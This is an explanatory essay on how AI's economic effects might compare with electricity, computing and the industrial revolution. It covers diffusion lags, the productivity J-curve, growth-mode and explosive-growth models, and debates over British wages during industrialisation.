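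David replied that computers were less common than they looked. They provided about 5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1985, and about 14% in 1990. By this measure, computers had spread about as far in the economy that Solow described as electricity had in American factories soon after 1900.

David first made this argument while productivity growth was still slow, so later growth was a fair test of it. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the initial speed-up to making and using information technology. After that decade, growth slowed again, whereas the high growth that began in the 1920s had lasted into the 1970s. The comparison with electricity therefore predicted when the computing gains would start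 better than it predicted how long they would last. David had warned that a surge was not certain and that computers might not follow the same curve as the dynamo.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain why some technologies raise productivity growth for longer than others. The light bulb did so only while people were still installing it, whereas the dynamo kept prompting further inventions and the microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has something in common with both the dynamo and the microscope, but expect businesses to take a long time to absorb it.

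The delay has shortened over time. Sizeable gains arrived about sixty years after Watt's patent, about forty after Edison's power station, and about twenty-five after the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. Three cases with debatable starting dates are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to think that AI must take as long as electricity, and a delay of ten or fifteen years would fit them quite well.

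### Why productivity may seem to fall first

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology usually also has to invest in the new buildings, skills, organisation and equipment that the technology needs before it raises output much. These complementary investments can cost far more than the technology. David notes that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. National accounts treat a new building as investment, but most spending on retraining and reorganisation as an ordinary cost, as if it produced nothing lasting. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this affects the productivity figures.

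A hypothetical boatyard has 100 workers, who build 100 small boats a year. When it adopts a new technology, it takes ten of them off boatbuilding for two years to redesign how the yard works. Each year of this work adds two boats to annual output from then on, while the yard's measured labour and capital stay the same.

| Year | Workers building boats | Workers reorganising the yard | Boats built | Measured productivity compared with the start |
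|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10% lower |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 92 | 8% lower |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 104 | 4% higher |

A statistician who counts only boats and paid workers will find that the yard's productivity fell and then rose. But in the first year the yard also developed a better way of building boats, which took as much labour as building ten boats. If that counts as output, the yard produced the equivalent of 100 boats and its productivity did not fall. From the third year, the statistician overstates productivity growth by treating the four extra boats as pure technical progress, when they are the return on an asset that the statistician never recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

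Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017 if they counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. Estimates like this depend on valuing things that nobody buys or sells, but there is independent evidence that the hidden assets exist. David cites research showing that companies that used many computers had unusually high stock-market values compared with their physical assets. In other studies, computers seemed to earn implausibly high returns until researchers allowed for the training and reorganisation that came with them.

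The J-curve is easily misused to excuse weak productivity figures. The boatyard's output in the first year would have been the same if its redesign had been useless. David warned that firms exploring a new technology also spend money on "blind alleys" and may never get it back. Weak productivity figures are therefore consistent with large gains from AI later, but they are not evidence that those gains will come.

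### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" for important technologies too, including electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, in a process they divide into four stages.

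Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Application, which Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation, turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion follows, and may require changes to organisations, laws and customs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives different obstacles and a different kind of evidence for each stage. The table adds the matching stage in the history of the factory.

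| Stage | Factory electricity | AI | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The dynamo and the motor | Language models | Researchers crowding around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Application | Lathes built to take a motor | A code editor with AI | Unreliable results | Trials with real users |
| Adoption | An owner buys motors | A person makes a simple app | Learning time, safety | Surveys |
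| Diffusion | New layouts across industry | Products and services tailored to each person | Organisations, laws, customs | Economic statistics |

Self-driving cars show how the second stage can hold up a technology. AlphaZero, an AI system, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Cars also improve with practice, but they have to practise on roads where mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand it only gradually, over more than two decades. A related problem is that much of what people know at work has never been written down, so an AI system cannot learn it from text.

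Users are right to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

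Narayanan and Kapoor apply David's factory example to the fourth stage, and they expect offices, courts and hospitals to reorganise just as slowly. Institutions can resist change for a very long time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by not modernising.

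Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve very fast, so news about what AI can do is little evidence for or against their argument. They wrote in the guide that a new breakthrough should not make anybody doubt their view, and that a disappointing model should not persuade anybody of it. By their account, the mathematical results of 2026 are progress in invention, and only records of use and output can show whether they were right to expect slow effects.

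Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to build better versions of themselves. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance of AI systems doing this by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the same regulators, customers and untrained staff would still slow the adoption of a better model. That is convincing for drug trials or air traffic control, but much less so for work done entirely on computers, where a capable enough AI system could do much of the reorganising itself.

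### Whether software can skip the delay

Electricity needed copper wires, motors and new buildings, whereas a company can release an AI model to the whole world in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption can still be slow because it is about "software use, not availability". People have to change their habits and learn what a tool gets wrong. In the guide, they note that almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The models were a click away, so a shortage of wires or machines can't explain the low use.

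The guide also covers the popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Two months is long enough for curious people to try a chatbot, but not for a firm to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant release has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think diffusion feels much faster than it is because people once had years to get used to a technology as its price fell, and now have to decide at once whether to use each new feature.

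David faced an earlier version of this objection from critics who thought computers were spreading too fast for the dynamo to be a useful comparison. Computers did spread faster on the simplest measure. Electric drive took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power, while David estimated that computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services from business equipment. But motors that drove individual tools mattered more for productivity than motors that only replaced a steam engine. The share of motors driving individual tools grew by about 26% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly as fast as the computers' share grew between 1979 and 1997. David warned against reading much into such a close match.

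The reply is right that release is only one step, but "slightly faster" may be too low an estimate. Part of electricity's forty-year delay came from the need to build power stations and wires. According to David and Wright, factory electrification gathered momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities became the main source of power and their prices fell sharply in real terms. AI needs data centres, but its users already have computers and internet connections, so it should skip some of the delay. It cannot easily skip the redesign of work, however. Computing needed far less rebuilding than electricity did, and it still took about twenty-five years to show large gains.

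### Resilience and diffusion as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a policy conclusion from the view that AI will spread slowly. If its benefits and harms come mainly from its use, governments have time to act and should concentrate on how people use it. The slides recommend funding training, AI literacy, open data and energy supply to promote diffusion. These are complementary investments, so a government that funds them in effect pays some of the cost of adopting AI to bring the gains sooner.

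To guard against catastrophic misuse, they recommend resilience, meaning many separate defences that let a society absorb a shock. They reject nonproliferation, which would keep the most powerful models in a few hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. The slides add that it concentrates power and makes any shock more sudden.

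The case for resilience does not follow from slow diffusion, because a criminal group can misuse a model before hospitals and law firms have reorganised to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and argue for resilience separately. They also say that many readers, including Thompson, accept their economics but remain unconvinced about safety, which is a consistent position. The history of the factory motor is a reason to be patient about productivity gains, but it is almost no help in deciding how many people should have access to a dangerous model.

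### A slow start and a possible revolution

Electricity may also be a good guide only to AI's first decades. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology. Such technologies usually bring broad economic, military and political changes, but gradually and at different times in different places. If AI eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, however, Garfinkel expects a period of unusually deep change, and thinks the closest parallels would be the beginning of farming and the industrial revolution.

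People who compare AI to electricity and people who compare it to the industrial revolution could therefore both be right, but about different decades. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this to some extent. They decline to predict what will follow the world of advanced AI they describe, because nobody at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have predicted electricity or computers. But they do not accept Garfinkel's condition, and expect people to move to new tasks as AI takes over existing ones, especially telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

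If Garfinkel is right, a slow start is weak evidence against a later revolution, since AI would spread slowly at first whether or not a revolution followed. Electric motors could drive lathes, but people took forty years to work out where the lathes should stand. An AI system that could do most human work could also do much of that planning, so the delay might shrink as AI's effects grew.

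## The view that AI will speed up growth as farming and industry did

Some writers think AI could not only shorten the delay but also make the world economy grow many times faster, as farming and then industry did, so that a century's worth of change would fit into a few years. They expect AI to multiply the growth rate by about as much as farming or industry did, but because growth is already high, change would come at a faster pace.

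### How large a change "transformative" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short definition of transformative AI, then a longer one to help people judge whether it had arrived. Under the longer definition, an AI system would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition on the scale of farming or industry. A system would also probably qualify if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or jobs accounting for more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. Karnofsky also included surveillance systems, autonomous weapons and similar technology if they became the main cause of such a transition.

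Transformative AI would not need to match people at everything. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify through its discoveries. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and this belief was an important reason why he made AI a high priority for the Open Philanthropy Project, the funder he worked for.

His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later found that most newcomers underestimated how large a change the definition describes. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds much the same but usually refers to a far smaller change. To show how large a change he meant, he charted six measures over three thousand years: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity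 to make war, and the share of people living in democracies.

All six measures improve sharply soon after 1800. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* puts average life expectancy at about 25 to 30 years throughout the pre-industrial period, followed by a rise of about 36 years by 2000. World output per person stayed between about $90 and $200 a year, in 1990 prices, from ancient times until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. The Black Death killed nearly a tenth of humanity but did not lastingly change the trend in any of the six measures. A complete cure for cancer would add less than three years to American life expectancy, so it would fall far short of transformative by this standard.

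The charts are better evidence of the size of the change than of its cause. Muehlhauser assumes that the industrial revolution produced these gains, but admits that this may be wrong and is hard to prove. He also found no usable long-run figures for happiness or trust between people.

Open Philanthropy later used a definition that is easier to check. According to its report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, its researcher Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. At 25%, the world economy would double about every three years. The definition is also narrower than Karnofsky's, because it leaves out AI that could change the world permanently without extra growth, such as AI surveillance that makes a government impossible to remove.

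Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought people were using the word "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, so they divided the concept into three levels. At every level, the change must be irreversible in practice. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

| Level | What AI would change | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
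| Transformative | Most important parts of life, with higher productivity across the economy | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | Farming, industry |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call their middle level "transformative", as Karnofsky does his concept, but set a much lower threshold for it. An official who reads that AI will be "transformative" might prepare for something like electricity when the writer meant something like the industrial revolution. They also leave open whether AI must pass through the lower levels first. If it can skip them, governments may not see milder changes beforehand that would alert them to larger ones.

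### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate from past accelerations in growth how fast the next one might be. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output from two million BCE to the present. For most of that time, these are estimates of population, because nearly everybody lived close to subsistence and twice as many people meant about twice the output.

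Three modes fit these figures well. The last two columns of the table, calculated from his doubling times, show how much faster each mode was than the one before and what would follow if the next mode sped up by the same ratio.

| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode | Next doubling time at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | – |
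| Farming | 909 years | 246 times faster | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times faster | 2.3 weeks |

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 246 gives 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow about seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson called such results "fantastic", but pointed out that a similar forecast would have sounded just as fantastic before farming or industry. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

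His estimate of when the next mode will begin is less precise. If world output grows as much during the industrial mode as it did during foraging or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of output another way gives 2067 or 2075.

The forecast of a few weeks also depends on how Hanson joined the modes together. If x is the output of the new mode and y that of the old, he combined them as

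(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this adds the two. The new mode takes over more suddenly when a is higher, and very gradually when a is near zero. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which also helped farmers. Because the change to industry was so gradual, industry did not become the larger part until 2020, and growth had not yet reached its full industrial speed. This is why Hanson estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years when the world economy was taking more than twice as long to double.

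When Hanson simply added the modes, he needed four of them, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Growth then sped up only about 15-fold and 4-fold in the last two steps, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. Both curves fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. Hanson also tested them by forecasting the twentieth century from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold, compared with 35-fold on the four-mode curve and 22-fold on the three-mode curve, which he preferred.

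The history therefore doesn't show whether the economy would double in weeks or in four years. But even doubling in four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, close to Cotra's threshold.

Hanson suggests that a new mode starts as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest, an account that is useful whichever curve is right. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. If 1% of the economy doubled every year while the rest doubled every twenty years, the fast part would add less than one percentage point to growth in its first year, but it would make up half the economy after about seven years.

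### Why AI that does research could speed up growth

Ratios between growth modes do not explain why growth speeds up. Economists usually look for the reason in the way people produce ideas, and many use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · A^φ · R^λ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how much they raise output, and dA/dt is the amount added to it each year. R is research input, such as the number of scientists. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall speed.

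If δ = 0.02, φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and A and R both start at 1, research adds 0.02 in the first year, so technology grows by 2%. Once A has reached 4, the same researchers would add 0.04 a year, because the square root of 4 is 2, but that is only 1% of 4. To keep technology growing at 2%, the world needs twice as many researchers. If their number grows with population at 1% a year, it doubles in about seventy years, which is also how long A takes to reach 4 at 2% growth, so technology keeps growing at a steady 2%.

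If AI does the research instead, and society spends a fixed share of its output on it, output rises in line with A, so R does too. When A reaches 4, R is also 4, and research adds 0.02 × 2 × 4 = 0.16 a year. That is 4% of the stock, double the earlier growth rate, with no increase in population.

| Year | Technology if research grows with population | Its growth rate | Technology if output buys research | Its growth rate |
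|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 2% | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 2% | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 6 | 2% | 100 | 20% |

The last two columns would reach infinity in year 100, so some assumption must fail before then. Growth speeds up in this example because φ and λ add up to more than 1. If φ were −1, so that discoveries got harder much faster, technology would take fifty years to double and its growth rate would fall from 2% to 1% over that time, even with AI doing the research.

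The same mechanism connects AI to farming. For most of history, better crops fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the last century or so, families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so greater wealth no longer led to more people. AI could restore the link between wealth and ideas, because a richer world could build more AI systems to do research. Electric motors could not restore it, so on this view AI belongs with farming and industry.

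AI could also do the ordinary work of producing goods and services. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, with machines that can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically by itself. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not be enough without automated production.

Hanson had estimated how much faster an economy might grow if machines could do every job. In the simplest model of Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper, labour accounts for 0.25 of production, ordinary computers for 0.02, and buildings, skills and other capital for 0.5. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. With people doing the work, annual growth is

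(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

If machines can replace all workers, labour's 0.25 moves to computers and the result is

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy would double about every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth would rise because firms could buy machines to do the work at a falling price, whereas the supply of labour had previously grown only as fast as the population. Wages could then fall as fast as computer prices, though people who owned a share of the machines might become much richer.

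Hanson called his numbers conservative, but they depend heavily on computer prices. If prices halved only every ten years, the same formula would give growth of about 12.5% a year. That is still several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades, but well short of Cotra's threshold.

### Roodman's accelerating curve

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to describe the whole history of growth without separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when about four million people produced $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices, to 2019, when the figure was $73.6 trillion. He fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which growth gets faster as the economy gets larger:

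growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant. Growth is steady if B is 0 and accelerates if B is above 0. Roodman put B at about 0.55 in a later online discussion. At that value, growth becomes about 46% faster each time output doubles, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling took 20 years, the next three would take about 14, 9 and 6. The doubling times would add up to about 63 years, at which point output would be infinite.

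Roodman added random shocks to the curve, to represent events such as plagues and wars, and ran it forward from 2019 thousands of times. Output reached infinity in nearly every run. The median date was 2047, with a likely range of sixteen years on either side. Roodman does not believe this will happen. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues drew a similar curve for population, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date apparently chosen as a joke. A little over eight billion people were alive on that day, and population growth has roughly halved since its peak in 1968.

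Roodman takes an infinite result as a sign that the model leaves something out. In one version that includes natural resources, which the economy uses up as it grows, output soars and then collapses. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth. The curve also fits the last two centuries poorly. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than one would expect from the earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than expected.

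### Poor data and only two transitions

All these curves rely on estimates for periods when nobody measured output and population counts were rare. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. They all appeared to him to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel analysed the standard population data up to 1700, he could not rule out a steady growth rate.

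Growth sped up around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-time jump would explain the evidence at least as well. For instance, potatoes and maize from the Americas helped population surge in Europe and Asia after 1500. That surge could look like part of a long acceleration, but it could only happen once.

Hanson's account of growth modes does not need a continuous trend, but it relies on only two past jumps in the growth rate, and the estimated size of the first depends on guesses about foragers. These jumps would also be a poor guide to a future one if the two transitions had unrelated causes. Garfinkel suspects that growth among foragers depended mostly on human evolution, and that farming economies grew by clearing land, improving crops and acquiring draught animals. Industrial societies had fossil fuels,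 widespread education and organised research. Such different causes give no reason to expect a third jump of about the same size.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that bad data should make people less certain about everything, including the idea of a single jump. He thinks continuous acceleration is the simpler explanation and that the figures after 1500, the best available, clearly show it. Garfinkel answered that one transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same.

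Roodman replies in the same discussion that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 leads to an explosion. He accepts that growth may speed up in separate episodes, but notes that Hanson based his own extreme forecast on that assumption.

Garfinkel seems right that the ancient figures are too weak to support a forecast with a date. Christiano reads the history as only "maybe, maybe not", though he considers even that a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. So the argument for faster growth has to rest mainly on what AI could do to research and production. Garfinkel doubts the growth curves, but he still expects deep change if AI replaces most human labour.

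### Diminishing returns and tasks that stay slow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a more specific idea, that AI systems will improve themselves and quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that its defenders have not justified the growth they assume. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, one of the people he criticises is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected further improvement to get easier as AI systems became more capable. Bostrom relied partly on the record of computer hardware, which doubled in power about every 18 months. Thorstad replies that over the past fifty years each further gain in hardware added less intelligence than the one before, so improvement has been getting harder.

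In Jones's equation, that is a reason to expect a low φ or λ, which makes acceleration less likely. But growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns. In the example in which growth rose from 2% to 20%, each advance made the next one harder, and research spending grew fast enough to make up for it. Growth could also speed up without any AI system being much more intelligent than a person, because millions of copies of an ordinary researcher would increase R enormously.

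The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised a different problem in 2017: the slowest essential tasks can hold back everything else. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in offices and laboratories and two spent waiting to see how patients fare. If AI made the office and laboratory work a thousand times faster, that work would take about three days, but the wait for patients' results would still take two years. Development would be five times faster, and improving the AI further would make almost no difference.

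When machines make some goods very cheap, people can end up spending a larger share of their income on whatever is still scarce. Farming is now a small part of rich economies partly because it became far more productive after 1800. Further gains in farming therefore add little to total growth in those economies.

This limit lasts only as long as some essential task stays slow. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that growth could still explode in their model if machines took over every task. Hanson had also considered jobs that only people can do, perhaps because customers want a human to serve them. When he let human labour keep 5% of production, growth slowed only a little, with the economy doubling every 27 months instead of every 18. The results differ because Hanson assumed that plenty of machines can make up for a shortage of people, while Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed that they mostly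 cannot. Much of the dispute over explosive growth is about which assumption is closer to the truth. The answer probably varies by industry, since more computing can easily replace a programmer but cannot make a patient recover sooner.

### Jack Clark's claim that the acceleration has begun

In the Per Jacobsson lecture at the IMF's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic told central bankers and economists that the speed-up has already begun. He published the text two days later as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark 2026). It uses "singularity" to mean a time when AI makes science and technology advance so quickly that people struggle to keep up. This meaning is looser than the one Thorstad attacks, and it does not require infinite output.

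Clark began with the problem in Jones's equation. He said that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers and got less from each. He thinks AI has changed this by taking over parts of the work, most obviously in software. Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He also cited AI's part in solving old mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He expects all of science to speed up in the coming years and thinks general-purpose technologies may start to arrive more often.

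In the equation's terms, Clark claims that research input has begun to depend on computing power as well as the number of scientists. His examples support this to some extent, though how much research AI can do without people is still in dispute. Producing ten times as much code does not mean having ten times as many ideas, and none of his examples measures economic output. Mathematics is also the field where slow tasks matter least, since a proof needs no patients or laboratory. The AI-designed drugs he mentioned are still in trials, where Aghion, Jones and Jones would expect the delay.

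Clark told his readers that he both describes AI's progress and helps cause it, and his company would benefit if finance ministers believed him. But later evidence can test his claim. If he is right, discoveries should speed up first in fields that need only computers, and then in medicine, materials and manufacturing as AI systems take over more of the physical work.

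## The view that workers need new protections, as after industrialisation

Even if AI speeds up growth, pay may not rise with it. Many people who compare AI to the industrial revolution are thinking of British workers. Industry eventually made nearly everybody richer, but on this view factory owners received most of the gains for decades, and workers did well only after politics changed. Supporters of this view conclude that governments should protect workers now, so that nobody has to wait as long again. Their argument depends on two claims that historians dispute: that pay lagged behind growth, and that reform ended the lag.

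### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named this period after Engels. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

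Suppose a worker in 1780 produced £100 of goods a year and earned £60. At these growth rates, a worker in the same job in 1840 would have produced £146 and earned £67. The amount left for the owners of capital and land would have almost doubled, from £40 to £79.

| Period | Growth in output per worker, a year | Growth in the real wage, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
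| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages stagnated between 1800 and 1830, just when the new machines began to matter to the national economy. Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital. More productive industries needed machines, and a growing workforce in growing towns needed houses and streets. Firms could not easily use extra workers instead. Allen estimates that if labour had become 10% more expensive relative to capital, capital per worker would have risen by only about 2%. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, its owners could charge a lot for it, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth.

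High profits eventually ended the shortage. Workers on average saved nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and invested the money in new capital. Investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the mid-19th century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and pay then rose with productivity. Population growth also contributed to the lag in wages, because every extra worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the lag almost vanished.

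This account gives a reason not to share the gains early. In Allen's model, income had to shift to property owners because nobody else would save enough to pay for industrialisation, so higher wages in 1810 would have meant fewer mills and houses. This objection is weaker today because companies can raise money from pension funds and foreign savers as well as from their own profits.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that, on Allen's account, wages recovered by themselves after Engels' pause only because British capital needed people to work with it. More capital made workers scarcer and raised their pay. An AI system that can do a worker's whole job has the opposite effect. In Hanson's model of machines that replace workers, wages could fall as fast as computer prices, and further investment would not stop the fall.

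### The dispute over the wage figures

Gregory Clark's *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) uses the wages of building workers to trace English living standards over eight centuries, and gives a much more favourable picture of the industrial revolution. Clark combined faster real wage growth with slower output growth, and concluded that manual workers gained more than anyone else.

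Allen rejects both parts of this argument. He accepts some of Clark's price data but thinks other parts make the cost-of-living index worse, and an index built from the best of both is much closer to the older, gloomier one. Clark raised the estimate of output for 1801 partly because he found higher rents than the tax records showed. But his rents came from new lettings, which exceed average rents when prices are rising, as they were during the wars with Napoleon. Even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one.

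Nicholas Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the food they bought. For example, a mill worker might make 20 yards of cloth a week and earn 10 shillings, when a yard of cloth and a loaf of bread each cost a shilling. The wage is then worth 10 yards, half of what the worker makes. New machinery raises output to 30 yards, and the price of cloth falls to 8 pence, or two-thirds of a shilling. The same 10 shillings is now worth 15 yards, which is still half, so the employer's share has not grown, but the wage still buys only 10 loaves.

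If Crafts is right, early industrial Britain is a poor example of machines shifting income from workers to owners, and he tells economists to look elsewhere for one. The policy lesson would also change, because cheaper food would have helped British workers more than a tax on profits. Parliament kept grain expensive with import duties until 1846.

Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf point out a weakness in all these series. Most historians estimate a year's income from a day's pay without knowing how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf instead used the pay of men on annual contracts, and found that the usual estimates assume too short a working year in the industrial period. Workers' incomes in that period were higher than the standard figures suggest, but partly because they worked more days.

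Living standards probably did lag between about 1800 and 1840, since even the favourable series shows some lag. The lag's size and cause are much less certain than the figure of 12% suggests.

### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show how much the worst-hit workers lost. Mechanised spinning made cotton yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, but weaving was still done by hand, so weavers were in great demand. Their number grew from perhaps 75,000 in 1795 to about 240,000 in 1820. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated in 1910 that their average weekly earnings fell from about 20 shillings in 1806 to 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Prices also fell, but by far less.

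The power loom does not explain the fall in handloom weavers' pay well, because most of the fall had happened by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, up from about 2,400 in 1813. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and Irish migrants and, after 1815, discharged soldiers crowded into the trade. Power looms then made recovery impossible. Their number rose to about 100,000 by 1833 and 250,000 by 1850, while the number of cotton handloom weavers fell to about 43,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. Low pay had also slowed the adoption of power looms, because a mill owner had little reason to buy one while weavers would work for 6 shillings.

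The weavers repeatedly asked for help. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for them, and soldiers killed a man when thousands demonstrated in Manchester. In the 1830s a parliamentary committee supported local boards to set their pay, but the Commons refused again. A royal commission concluded in 1841 that the government could do little except encourage weavers to leave the trade. Many of their children found work in the mills, so the next generation shared in the gains. But a weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been in his sixties before average wages began to rise steadily.

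### Why wages eventually rose

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey attributes the recovery mostly to technology. The first textile machines replaced skilled adults, and mills could often staff them with children. Later machines were more complicated and needed skilled operators, and railways created many jobs that had not existed before. Frey therefore sees the main question about a new technology as whether it replaces workers or makes them more useful.

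Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put much more weight on power in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that technology does not automatically benefit most people. They agree that railways and other later inventions created new work, but they think employers shared the gains because workers organised and eventually won political rights. They also argue that people can push inventors towards machines that help workers.

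The timing supports Frey and Allen's account of how the recovery began. Real wages grew by 0.86% a year from 1830 to 1860, before the reforms of 1867 and 1884 gave most working men the vote and before trade unions gained secure legal status in 1871. Factory laws had begun to limit working hours by 1860, but they did not set pay.

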